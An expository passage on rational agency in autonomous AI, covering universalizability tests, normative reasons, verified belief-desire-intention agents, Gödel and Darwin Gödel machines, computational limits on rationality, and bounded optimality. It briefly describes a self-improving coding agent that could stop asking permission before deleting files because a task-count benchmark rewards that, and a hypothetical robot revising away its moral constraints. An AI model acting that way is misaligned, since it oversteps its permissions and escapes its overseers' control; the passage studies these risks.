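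Some terrible plans pass the first principle's test, such as poisoning a neighbour out of hatred. The poisoner could achieve his purpose even if everyone with such a hatred did the same. Hooker and Kim rule this out with a second principle, which forbids plans that interfere with other agents' plans. They argue that if the poisoner's reasons justify overriding his neighbour's plans, they would also justify the neighbour in overriding his. He would then be deciding that someone should stop him from doing what he decides to do. I don't think this follows. Two shipwrecked sailors might fight over a plank that can hold only one of them. Each can accept that the other has an equally good reason to push him off without deciding that the other should succeed, so neither contradicts himself.

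The claim that incoherent reasons explain nothing is also questionable. When someone tells a convenient lie because she expects most other people to keep telling the truth, we understand why she did it. If her lie isn't an action, it is no different from a hiccup, and it's hard to see how anyone could blame her for it. The conclusion that autonomous machines are ethical therefore depends heavily on a narrow definition of "action".

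The test may still be useful to people who review software. When a shopper asks "what if everyone did this?", the question is usually hypothetical. But if a thousand banks install the same lending program, they will all follow the same rule, and a reviewer should ask whether the rule still works when they do.

### Reasons for having a goal

Hooker and Kim test whether an agent's reasons are consistent. In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (2023), the philosophers Ava Thomas Wright and Jacob Sparks want a machine to assess whether its goals are worth pursuing, which is closer to substantive rationality. They start from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's criticism of machines that optimise a fixed objective. King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold, and a machine could follow a careless instruction just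 as literally. Russell would have machines try to learn what people want and remain uncertain about it, so that they have an incentive to ask people before acting.

Wright and Sparks consider this an improvement, but they think Russell should have gone further, because people sometimes want things that aren't good. They argue that a machine should respond to *normative reasons*, which are considerations that really count in favour of something. They would not call a machine intelligent if it found brilliant means to a pointless end, even if people wanted that end. They don't claim that machines could have the kind of freedom Kant thought morality requires.

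Sparks and Wright's related paper, *Human-Centered AI* (2023), gives the example of Ebenezer, who works tirelessly for money and neglects everyone he knows. His preferences are consistent. An AI assistant that took its idea of rationality from economics would check that he wasn't confused about what he wanted and then help him get richer. An assistant modelled on Aristotle's ethics would treat his goal as mistaken, since Aristotle thought reasoning well includes choosing good ends. It would try to help him have the right amount of money for a good life.

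Many people would rather not own the second assistant. Ebenezer might reasonably say that his life is his own business, and Sparks and Wright take this objection seriously. They prefer to answer that a machine would have to learn about the human good from human beings, whose feelings provide much of the evidence for it, so it could never simply ignore what people think. They admit that this doesn't fully remove the worry about paternalism. They also consider a thinner standard, which has the machine defer to people's choices unless those choices harm others. But if Ebenezer's greed harms only him, a machine with this standard would go back to helping him get richer.

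It is also technically harder for an assistant to learn what is good for Ebenezer than to learn what he prefers. It can learn a lot about his preferences by watching what he chooses, and economists have had theorems for inferring preferences from choices since at least the 1960s. To learn what is good for him, it would have to work out how money, friendship and everything else he might choose contribute to a good life, and his choices are poor evidence of that. Sparks and Wright acknowledge that nobody has yet developed the formal tools for this.

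### A machine that can reject its reasons

The philosopher Frodo Podschwadek raises a different problem. Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, argues that a machine able to make moral choices must also be able to choose against morality. His example is a maintenance robot called MU14. Frank, a large and slightly drunk co-worker, is blocking a doorway and won't move. MU14 has three relevant beliefs:

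| Belief | Content |
| --- | --- |
| A | Tasering Frank would clear the doorway. |
| B | Tasering Frank would be morally wrong. |
| C | Belief B is a valid reason not to do it. |

Frank is safe as long as MU14 holds belief C. But Podschwadek thinks MU14 is morally autonomous only if it can examine that belief and give it up. If its makers have fixed the belief permanently, MU14 will behave well, but it deserves praise only for functioning well, as a sharp knife does.

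MU14 might abandon belief C without malfunctioning. Moral rules conflict and leave many situations uncovered, and a clever robot would probably notice. It might then improve the rules, or it might conclude that such a patchy system gives it no reason to leave Frank alone. Hooker and Kim could say that a robot that tasered Frank would no longer be acting autonomously, but that wouldn't protect Frank.

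Podschwadek says such robots might be as reliable as people on average. If they turn out to be less reliable, he expects governments to demand safeguards that stop the robots from revising their moral rules. He isn't sure this would be technically possible without restricting the rest of their reasoning.

His objection is a problem for anyone who wants to require machines to act on good reasons, because the more freely a machine can criticise its reasons, the less its designers can guarantee about what it will do. Most engineers would happily give up the praise to keep that guarantee. The title of a survey of the field by the computer scientists Louise Dennis and Marija Slavkovik, *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, reflects this preference.

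### Proving what an agent will choose

Dennis and her colleagues have built agents that act for explicit reasons and can't revise the rules behind them. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) separates a machine's high-level decisions from the control of its motors and sensors. In a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake, for example, a control system reads the sensors and keeps the wheels turning at the right speed. Another component translates the sensor readings into simple statements, so the coordinates (3.02, 7.98) might become "at square (3, 8)". A third component, the *rational agent*, uses these statements to decide where to go and what to do.

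The rational agent is a program in a *belief-desire-intention* language. Its beliefs are the statements it stores as true, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. (These terms name data in the program and don't imply that the robot has a mind.) The programmer also writes plans, each with conditions and steps. One of the search robot's plans for leaving a square applies if the robot believes that it is at that square, that no human is there, and that it hasn't yet checked some other square. The steps are to record the first square as empty and move to the unchecked one.

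If someone asks why the robot moved on, an engineer can point to the conditions of that plan. Those conditions are the real reason, because the program ran the plan when they held. A language model can also write out reasons, but they may not be what produced its answer.

Because the agent is an ordinary program, Dennis and colleagues can prove things about it with a *model checker*, software that searches every possible run of a program for one that violates a given property. Their version runs the agent's actual code, works out which reports the agent could receive, and tries all the combinations. With three yes-or-no reports, there are 2³ = 8 combinations at each step and 8 × 8 = 64 sequences over two steps. The number grows quickly, so checking even a fairly small agent can take a lot of computation.

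One property for the search robot has this form:

B found_human ⇒ ◇( B is_free ∨ I make_free )

Here B means "the robot believes", I means "the robot intends", and ◇ now means "at some future moment". The property being checked is that if the robot believes it has found a trapped human, it will eventually either believe she is free or intend to free her. If the checker finds no run that violates this property, it holds for every run of the robot's program.

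The proven property only concerns what the robot does after it believes it has found a human, so the proof doesn't guarantee that anyone gets rescued. If the robot's heat sensor misses a woman under the rubble, the robot never forms that belief, and it drives away without violating the property.

Dennis and colleagues chose this limitation deliberately. An ordinary safety proof would try to establish □¬bad, which means that nothing bad will ever happen. They replace it with □B¬bad, which means that the agent will always believe that nothing bad happens. They aim to show that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. Proving the stronger claim would require a model of the whole disaster site. Any such model would leave things out, and people relying on the proof might never learn its assumptions.

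Their method keeps these assumptions separate. If another engineer can show that the sensor detects everyone within a metre, she can combine this with the proof about the agent and draw a conclusion about real people. In a talk, Fisher summarised the approach as verifying "not what system does, but what it tries to do". This is close to Broome's idea of rationality. Lois, who ate the contaminated fish with no reason to suspect it, would have passed such a check.

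The group later applied the method to ethics. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, consider machines that must sometimes choose between bad options. Suppose an unmanned aircraft loses power and can land either in a field, where it may damage crops, or on a road, where it may hit someone. In their ETHAN system, a separate planner proposes the options and labels each with the ethical principles it would violate. The agent then ranks the options by a policy that people wrote. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a model checker verified that the agent chooses to violate a principle only if every other available plan is worse.

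"Worse" here means worse according to the policy. If the policy ranks crops above people, the aircraft will land on the road and the proof will still be correct. The proof will also be correct if the planner fails to detect the people and labels the road harmless.

ETHAN's design suggests how a system might include a learned component without giving it the final decision. The planner can use methods that nobody knows how to verify, as long as a simpler agent chooses among its proposals. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends this division more generally, with symbolic agents making a system's main decisions so that engineers can check them. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends belief-desire-intention agents for the same reason. The method works much less well for a machine that learns its own principles,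 and *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) considers a full formal proof unrealistic for a complete, complex system.

### Proving that a change is an improvement

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a machine that, unlike the search robot, can change its own program, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

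A Gödel machine starts with a program for its ordinary work, which may be quite poor, and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a list of axioms describing its hardware, its own code, what its designers know about its surroundings, and its utility function. A typical utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) ]

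Here r(t) is the reward at time t, T is the end of the machine's life, and E is the expected value. The proof searcher looks for a new piece of code together with a proof of this statement:

u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep running the present code)

When it finds one, the machine runs the new code, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. The machine doesn't need to calculate either utility exactly. Suppose a change takes 1,000 steps to install and shortens a task from 400,000 steps to 200,000. A proof that the change saves more steps than it takes to install could be short.

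Schmidhuber proves that these changes are globally optimal in a particular sense. The machine compares each change with keeping its present code, which includes continuing the search and using whatever it finds later. If waiting for a much better change had higher expected utility than accepting a small improvement now, the machine couldn't prove that it should switch. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. It also takes the utility function as given, so a Gödel machine could become extremely good at pursuing a worthless goal.

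The machine must also ignore every improvement it can't prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and some of these could be about useful changes. A real machine would miss many more improvements because it would run out of time or memory. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, human programmers can't do much either. This isn't very convincing, since programmers improve software all the time by trying things out.

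### Replacing proof with testing

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the requirement of proof because, they say, nobody can in practice prove that most changes to an AI system will help. Even a new testing tool may not improve a coding agent, for instance, because its effect depends on the task and on how developers trained the underlying language model. A tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. Their system instead makes the change and measures the result.

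The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its past attempts, suggests an improvement, and edits its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Keeping weaker agents matters because a change that lowers the score may make a better one possible later. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, scored lower than their parents.

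After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system found fairly ordinary improvements, such as replacing a few lines instead of a whole file, and making several attempts and choosing the best. When Zhang and colleagues used the same agent to make every change, progress soon tapered off. The full system also did better than a version that kept only the latest working agent.

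These scores are somewhat inflated because the system chose its best agent using some of the same tasks. On Polyglot, for example, the best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench figure comes from a subset of tasks used during the search, so it may be too high as well. But the improvement wasn't just luck or specific to one benchmark. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%.

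The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change its language model's weights or the procedure that chose which agents to modify. Later systems have relaxed the second restriction or changed how they choose agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit its procedure for modifying itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive whole lines of descent are.

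A test score is a much weaker reason for a change than a proof. Schmidhuber's machine would need to prove that a change raises its expected utility over the rest of its life, whereas Zhang and colleagues' system only tests the new agent on some programming tasks. Zhang and colleagues warn that if those tasks don't measure safety, repeated changes could make an agent less safe while its score rises. For example, an agent might save time by no longer asking permission before deleting files, and a benchmark that only counts completed tasks would reward it. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored the changes, and found no evidence of harmful behaviour.

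## Why no physical machine can be perfectly rational

Schmidhuber's machine changes its program only when it has a proof that the change will help. Zhang and colleagues gave up on such proofs because nobody can find most of them in practice. Much more ordinary decisions have the same problem, because working out the best thing to do takes time and memory, and every physical machine has limited amounts of both.

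*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, defines a perfectly rational agent as one that acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility, given the information it has. Because this requirement applies at every instant, it leaves the agent no time to think. If the best action is to approve a loan now, a program that takes a tenth of a second to work this out is not perfectly rational. The paper concludes that perfectly rational agents don't exist outside trivial environments.

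The serious case against perfect rationality is that finding the best choice can take far too long, and that for some questions no amount of time is enough. A regulator would accept a delay of a tenth of a second, and might settle for what Russell and Subramanian call *calculative rationality*, which requires only that the agent eventually reach the choice that was best when it started thinking. But they point out that a chess program could meet this standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move.

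### Checking beliefs for consistency

At a minimum, coherence requires that an agent's beliefs could all be true together. The most straightforward way to check this is with a *truth table*, which lists every combination of true and false for the basic propositions. The beliefs are consistent if all of them hold on at least one line. Two independent propositions have four combinations, and n of them have 2ⁿ. With 300 propositions there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more propositions in the same time, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

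The philosopher Christopher Cherniak worked out an extreme version of this argument in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988). He imagined a computer that checks one line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton, about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. In 20 billion years, his generous figure for the age of the universe, it would check about 1.8 × 10⁴¹ lines. A table for 138 propositions has 3.5 × 10⁴¹ lines, so the computer would not have finished it. (The article gives the crossing time as 2.9 × 10⁻²³ seconds, apparently a slip for 2.9 × 10²³ crossings per second, but the total is right. Using the modern estimate of 13.8 billion years lowers the limit by one proposition.) In the same article, Cherniak guesses that a person's general knowledge runs to about 100,000 items.

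Andrews's linear program for finding Dutch books has this problem too. It is quick to solve for its size, but it needs a constraint for every possible state of the world. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no events have about a million states, which is manageable, but 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which makes this consistency test unusable.

A machine can easily stay consistent if it makes few judgments. A lending program that rejects every applicant and makes no predictions will never contradict itself. Consistency becomes difficult when the machine must also take in new information and draw the useful conclusions from it.

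Truth tables also cover only the simplest part of logic, which deals with whole statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "not". Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that once beliefs include "every" and "some", as in "every applicant with a guarantor repays", no program can determine in all cases whether a conclusion follows from them. Cherniak was surprised to find no earlier discussion of whether the ideal reasoner that philosophers assume would have to do what no algorithm can.

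### What computer scientists mean by "hard"

A truth table is a crude method, and someone might find a better one. Complexity theorists therefore study how fast the computation needed by the best possible method grows as the problem gets larger.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* compares two similar-looking problems about large numbers. A computer can use Euclid's algorithm to find out whether two 400-digit numbers have a common factor, which takes at most about 2,000 divisions. But factoring a single 400-digit number may be beyond all the computers and algorithms now available. The number of divisions Euclid's algorithm needs grows in proportion to the number of digits, while the number needed to try every possible factor multiplies with each added digit.

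The results in the rest of the argument use five terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | Some method's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. | Finding out whether two numbers have a common factor |
| NP | A proposed solution is quick to check, though it may be slow to find. | Finding truth values that make a list of statements all true |
| NP-hard | A fast method for this problem would give a fast method for everything in NP. | Finding the shortest tour of a list of cities |
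| PSPACE-complete | A modest amount of memory is enough, but the problem is as hard as any other that needs only modest memory, including everything in NP. | Choosing the best plan for a limited number of steps with unreliable sensors |
| Undecidable | No program answers every case correctly, however long it runs. | Deciding whether a conclusion follows from premises that use "every" and "some" |

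"Fast" here means in P. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that NP-hard problems have no fast general method. In *Computational Tractability and Conceptual Coherence*, Thagard (1993) examines why they accept this conjecture without a proof. Arguments from NP-hardness depend on the conjecture, but Church's theorem doesn't.

### Inference from evidence

Calculating expected utility requires probabilities, and a rational agent should revise them as evidence comes in. A *Bayesian network* stores these probabilities compactly. It lists the variables, draws an arrow from each to those it directly influences, and gives each variable a small table of probabilities. Suppose a lender records 30 yes-or-no facts about each applicant. A table of every combination would have about a billion entries. If each fact depends directly on at most three others, the network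 needs at most 30 × 8 = 240 numbers.

Storing the network is easy, but answering questions with it can be very hard. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. The idea is to turn a logic puzzle into a network. Each proposition becomes a fair coin toss, and further variables combine the tosses until the last one is true exactly when the tosses solve the puzzle. With n propositions,

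P(last variable is true) = number of solutions / 2ⁿ

This probability is above zero if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for calculating the probability would also be a fast method for solving the puzzle.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that rough estimates are hard too, once the agent has evidence to take into account. Their result matters because an agent may not need an exact probability. For example, if a puzzle with 300 propositions has one solution, the probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹, which any sensible lender would round to zero.

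Suppose a program could always estimate such probabilities to within 0.4. We give it the same network and ask for the probability that the first proposition is true, *given* that the puzzle is solved. If the proposition is true in every solution, the probability is 1 and the estimate is at least 0.6. If it is false in every solution, the estimate is at most 0.4. If it is true in some solutions and false in others, either value can lead to a solution. We therefore set the proposition to true if the estimate is above 0.5 and to false otherwise. With that value fixed, we do the same for the second proposition, and so on. After n questions, we have a solution if there is one.

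The same argument works for any margin of error below 0.5. Yet a program that answers "50%" to every question is never wrong by more than 0.5. So unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee estimates that are better than this by any fixed margin. (Dagum and Luby have a similar result for methods that use random numbers, which relies on a slightly stronger conjecture.)

The usual way to estimate probabilities is to sample. The lender's program could simulate many applicants, discard those who don't match the real one, and count how many of the rest repay. But if it knows 40 facts about her, and a simulated applicant has an independent 50% chance of matching each one, it will keep only about one in a trillion.

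Looking for the best explanation instead of computing a probability doesn't help either. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, consider a program that looks for the most probable set of hypotheses given the evidence. A fraud investigator might use such a program to explain several odd details in an application. Finding the most probable set is NP-hard, and so is finding a set that comes close. It is even NP-hard to find one with a probability of at least q, for any q between 0 and 1, so accepting a probability as low as 1% doesn't make the general problem easy.

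### Planning and AIXI

An agent that has its probabilities still has to choose what to do, and its first action may affect what it learns before the second. The search robot from the previous section can't see survivors through rubble, so its plan has to specify an action for each sequence of sensor readings it might receive. Suppose there are two possible readings and two possible actions at each step. A five-step plan then involves 31 choices, so there are about two billion possible plans. With ten steps, there are 1,023 choices and about 10³⁰⁸ possible plans.

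In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that planning of this kind is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is limited. In 1999 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that, without a time limit, no program can determine in every case whether some plan would succeed with a probability above a given threshold. This result holds for any amount of time and memory, so a faster computer can't help. If the agent gives steadily less weight to later rewards, it can ignore the distant future while losing little expected reward. This limits the number of steps again, though the problem may still be enormous.

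The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described what an agent might do if none of this mattered. His ideal agent, AIXI, considers every computer program that could be generating its observations. Each program that fits the observations so far gets a weight of

2^(−length of the program in bits)

so a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected reward according to this weighted mixture. It needs hardly any prior knowledge, because the true environment is somewhere on the list as long as some program can produce it.

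Nobody can build AIXI, because finding which programs fit its observations requires computing what each one outputs, and some programs run forever without producing anything more. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Hutter also designed a version limited to programs up to a certain length, with a time limit for each. Its running time still doubles with every extra bit of length. At 300 bits, less than 40 characters of text, the factor is again 2 × 10⁹⁰.

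### Deciding how long to think

Since thinking takes time and money, a sensible agent would weigh them against the benefit. Suppose another second of computation would improve a loan decision by $2 on average and cost 50 cents. The lender should keep computing. But finding out that the benefit is $2 also takes computation, so the lender has to decide whether to estimate it. Making that decision well takes more computation, and the same question arises again.

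In 1996, the economist John Conlisk argued that this regress makes it hard to treat bounded rationality as ordinary optimisation that also accounts for the effort of deciding. Russell and Subramanian note that deciding what to compute is often harder than the original decision. For example, a chess program with two minutes to choose a move would probably run out of time if it first searched for the best possible way to use those two minutes.

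Another economist, Barton Lipman, showed in 1991 that under certain conditions the infinite series of decisions reduces to a single problem with a solution. This answers the objection that optimal deliberation makes no sense, but it doesn't give a limited machine a way to calculate the solution.

In practice, something other than deliberation has to end the regress. *Minimal Rationality* (Cherniak, 1981) points out that people would face the same regress if they had to reason about which inferences to make, so much of the selection must happen without reasoning, through learned habits or evolved mechanisms. Designers could likewise give a machine a fixed rule, such as "stop after two seconds". The rule may work very well, as simple limits on how far a chess program looks ahead have done, but following it doesn't establish that two seconds is the best amount of time for a particular decision.

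### Why ordinary cases are often easier

The hardness results all concern the worst case. Complexity theorists measure a method by the slowest case of each size, so a problem can be NP-hard even if most cases that arise in practice are easy. Suppose a lender has 300 beliefs, each about a different applicant and unconnected to the others. A program can check them one at a time, using 600 truth-table lines instead of 2 × 10⁹⁰. Cherniak's computer would fail only because it builds the whole table. Engineers routinely check chip designs using programs that settle formulas with many thousands of propositions by ruling out huge blocks of combinations at once.

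This is a good answer to the claim that the theorems make useful reasoning impossible. But it doesn't show that a machine can act *only* rationally, because that requirement covers every case the machine might meet. Some people also create hard cases deliberately. Several widely used encryption systems rely on a published number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor it can read the messages. The primes follow from the published number by arithmetic, so an agent that drew every useful conclusion from its beliefs could read messages encrypted this way.

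Kwisthout and colleagues explain what makes ordinary cases easier. A Bayesian network is manageable if its connections are sparse in a particular way, which computer scientists measure by its *tree-width*. Roughly, this is the number of variables a program has to consider together as it works through the network piece by piece. For n variables with k possible values each and a tree-width of w, the cost of exact inference is roughly

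n × k^(w + 1)

Exact inference over 300 yes-or-no variables in a simple chain, which has a tree-width (w) of 1, takes about 1,200 steps. With a tree-width of 20, it takes about 630 million, which a laptop can handle. With a tree-width of 100, it takes about 8 × 10³², which no computer could finish. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) describes limits on tree-width and on the number of values per variable as the well-known conditions that make exact inference feasible.

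The world may not meet such conditions. If the borrowers in a town work for the same few employers and guarantee one another's loans, an accurate network of their finances may be very dense. A designer can leave out connections until the program runs quickly, but the program will then give exact answers about a simplified town, which could be badly wrong about the real one when the largest employer closes.

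### What approximation can and cannot do

Approximating the rational answer is also computationally hard in the general case. Many researchers would say that these limits don't matter because a machine only needs to approximate, and psychologists who model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner often say the same about people. Kwisthout and colleagues wrote their letter against this defence. They accept that minds probably use many quick, inexact methods, but deny that inexactness makes those methods fast. A sampling program runs quickly and gives good answers only on a restricted set of inputs, those for which the computation, exact or approximate, is tractable. Anyone who claims that the program is fast in general should therefore identify the restriction and show that the real problems satisfy it.

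Calling an answer "approximate" can also obscure how it is wrong. According to Kwisthout (2015), computer scientists usually mean that the answer's value is within some bound of the best answer's value. Suppose the most probable explanation of an odd application, at 30%, is that the applicant mislaid a payslip and made an innocent mistake in copying the figures. The next, at 29%, is that she forged the payslip. The second explanation is an excellent approximation to the first because it is almost as probable, but it would lead the bank to treat her very differently. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational*, makes a stronger claim about people: on a reasonable understanding of approximation, it is a mistake to view the mind as approximating Bayesian rationality.

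Training doesn't get around the theorems, although learned systems are the best evidence on the other side. A neural network trained on millions of cases can give a good answer almost at once to a question that would take an exact method centuries. But unless P equals NP, a fast network must get some cases of an NP-hard problem wrong once the cases are large enough. It does well because the cases it is given resemble those it trained on, which is a restriction of the kind Kwisthout and colleagues describe. Nobody can define this restriction precisely, as they can with tree-width, so it is difficult to know in advance when a case will fall outside it.

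This may matter little in a particular domain, such as chess. Mathematicians have proved that no fast algorithm can play perfect chess on boards of every size, whether or not P equals NP. The ordinary board has only 64 squares, so a complete table of best moves exists in principle, but it is far too large to compute or store. Chess programs still beat every human player, because they only have to play better than their opponents, who can't play perfectly either. Heads-up limit hold'em, which Parkes gave as an example of near-perfect play, is small enough for a computer to effectively solve.

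Cherniak drew a similar conclusion about people. He argued that having beliefs requires only *minimal rationality*, which means making some, but not all, of the useful inferences from one's beliefs and removing some, but not all, of the inconsistencies. Someone who lives below a dam, believes that it will break if it rains, and sees that it is raining should conclude that she needs to leave. If she stayed to check all her other beliefs for contradictions, she would drown. He concluded that it would be irrational for a creature with limited resources even to try to be perfectly consistent, and that this would still be true if it could use the whole galaxy as a computer.

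He lets the standard depend on how difficult each inference is for the reasoner, and a regulator could do the same. She could reasonably forbid a lender to give the same applicant a 0.61 chance of repaying and a 0.40 chance of defaulting, since simple addition shows that they total more than 1. Requiring the lender to find every inconsistency among 100,000 loan files would be unreasonable.

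## Bounded optimality, the standard of the best program for a limited machine

A regulator who accepts that no lender can find every inconsistency in its files still needs a standard to hold lenders to. Advocates of *bounded optimality* would have her judge the program that makes the decisions rather than each decision. A program meets this standard if no other program that the same machine could run would do better, on average, in the circumstances the machine will meet. Unlike perfect rationality, this standard is always achievable, because a machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, and at least one of them must do at least as well as all the others.

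### From good enough to the best program

In 1955 Herbert Simon described a more modest alternative to perfect rationality, in which an agent sets an *aspiration level* and takes the first option that reaches it. In 1956 he called this *satisficing*.

Suppose someone is selling a car. Offers arrive one at a time, spread evenly between $8,000 and $10,000, and each further offer costs her $40 in advertising and time. If she accepts the first offer above $9,600, she waits for five offers on average and sells for an average of $9,800, which leaves $9,600 after $200 in costs. No other aspiration level leaves her with more on average. If she already has an offer of $9,600, the next one has a one-in-five chance of beating it, by $200 on average, so the expected gain from waiting is $40, the same as the cost of another offer.

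Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but they say Simon's work never became a general method for designing agents. The car seller's rule leaves only her aspiration level to choose. She might do better by holding an auction, but she won't discover that by adjusting this number.

The mathematician I. J. Good came closer in 1971 with what he called type II rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A chess program rational in this sense would examine the positions that led it to the best move it could find within its time limit. But it would have to know which positions those were before examining them, and trying to work that out leads to the regress described in the previous section.

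In 1987 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz used the term "bounded optimality" for making the best use of computation, given the problems an agent expects to face and the resources it has. This standard covers a whole range of decisions rather than a single one. For example, a designer can ask which way of choosing chess moves works best over thousands of games, and can answer before any of them starts.

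### The definition

Russell and Subramanian made the idea precise in 1995. They treat an agent as a program *l* running on a machine *M*. The agent will meet one of a set of environments **E**, each with some probability. The designer has a utility function that scores everything that happens while the agent runs, and V(l, M, **E**) is the expected score. The bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = the program l, among all those M can run, with the highest V(l, M, **E**)

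The score depends on time because the world keeps changing while the program computes. A chess program that always searched to the end of the game would run out of time under tournament rules and score badly. Russell and Subramanian imagine a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which can hold any of 2^67,108,864 different programs. Very few of them play legal chess, but at least one, which they do not identify, has the best expected tournament result.

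The utility function represents what the designer values, and the program doesn't have to contain it or calculate expected utilities. A table of stored answers could be bounded-optimal if it scored highest, and so could a neural network that produces no explanation of its decisions. Bounded optimality is also no better than the axioms at ruling out bad goals. If a designer values late fees, the bounded-optimal lending program could be one that is very good at collecting them.

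Which program is best also depends on the environments. The best lending program in a boom may do very poorly in a recession, and a designer who gave recessions too low a probability will have picked the wrong program.

### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian worked out the best program for a simulated mail sorter. The machine scans the zip code on each letter and uses a neural network to choose a bin. Slower networks are more accurate. When the next letter arrives, the machine must immediately send the current one to a bin or it will jam. If no network has finished, it can put the letter in a reject bin.

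If the arrival time of the next letter is known, the machine should run the most accurate network that can finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second of running time lowers the answer's value by a fixed amount c, it should run the network with the highest q − ct, where q is the expected quality of its answer and t is its running time.

Now suppose letters arrive unpredictably, with the next one equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds. A fast network takes 1 second and is right 60% of the time, a slow one takes 3 seconds and is right 90% of the time, and rejected letters are worth nothing. A machine that runs only the slow network finishes in time for 70% of letters, so it sorts 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of all letters correctly.

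Now suppose the machine runs the fast network first and then the slow one. The slow network finishes after 4 seconds, in time for 60% of letters. For another 30%, the machine has only the fast network's answer. It sorts 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 72% of letters correctly, even though it spends a second on an answer it usually discards.

In their simulation, Russell and Subramanian chose from 40 networks whose accuracy rose with running time according to a formula they had picked. At six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power. The sequence's advantage grew as letters arrived less regularly.

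### When more computation is worth it

A program that can decide how long to compute needs a way to compare the benefit with the cost. The *value of a computation* is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the delay:

value = (expected value of the choice after computing) − (expected value of the choice now) − (cost of the time used)

Suppose a mail sorter has to decide whether a smudged digit is a 1 or a 7. The ink supports one reading better than the other, and the better-supported reading is right 70% of the time. The program can't tell directly which reading that is, but it can take quick, noisy samples, each of which favours the better-supported reading with probability 0.7. It goes with the majority. After one sample, its chance of being right is

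0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Each sample takes 1 unit of time, and sending the letter to its bin takes either 10 units or 100, depending on the machinery.

| Samples | Chance of picking the better-supported reading | Chance of being right | Correct decisions per 1,000 units, if acting takes 10 | Correct decisions per 1,000 units, if acting takes 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 50.0 | 5.00 |
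| 1 | 0.700 | 0.580 | **52.7** | 5.74 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.614 | 47.2 | 5.96 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.635 | 42.3 | 6.05 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.650 | 38.2 | **6.07** |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.660 | 34.8 | 6.06 |
| 31 | 0.990 | 0.696 | 17.0 | 5.31 |

With fast machinery, one sample gives the most correct decisions per unit of time (0.58/11). With slow machinery, seven samples do (0.650/107).

The value of a computation depends on how many correct decisions are lost to the delay. With fast machinery, the best program makes about 0.053 correct decisions per unit of time, so each unit of delay loses that many. Taking three samples instead of one raises the chance of being right by 0.034, but the two extra units of time lose 0.105 correct decisions. With slow machinery, a unit of delay loses only about 0.006, so the same two samples are worth taking. Going from seven samples to nine is not worthwhile, because it adds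 0.011 and loses 0.012.

A program that valued its samples one at a time would always stop after the first, even with slow machinery. A second sample can only confirm the first or produce a tie, and neither improves the decision. The program's calculation would leave out the value of taking the second and third samples together.

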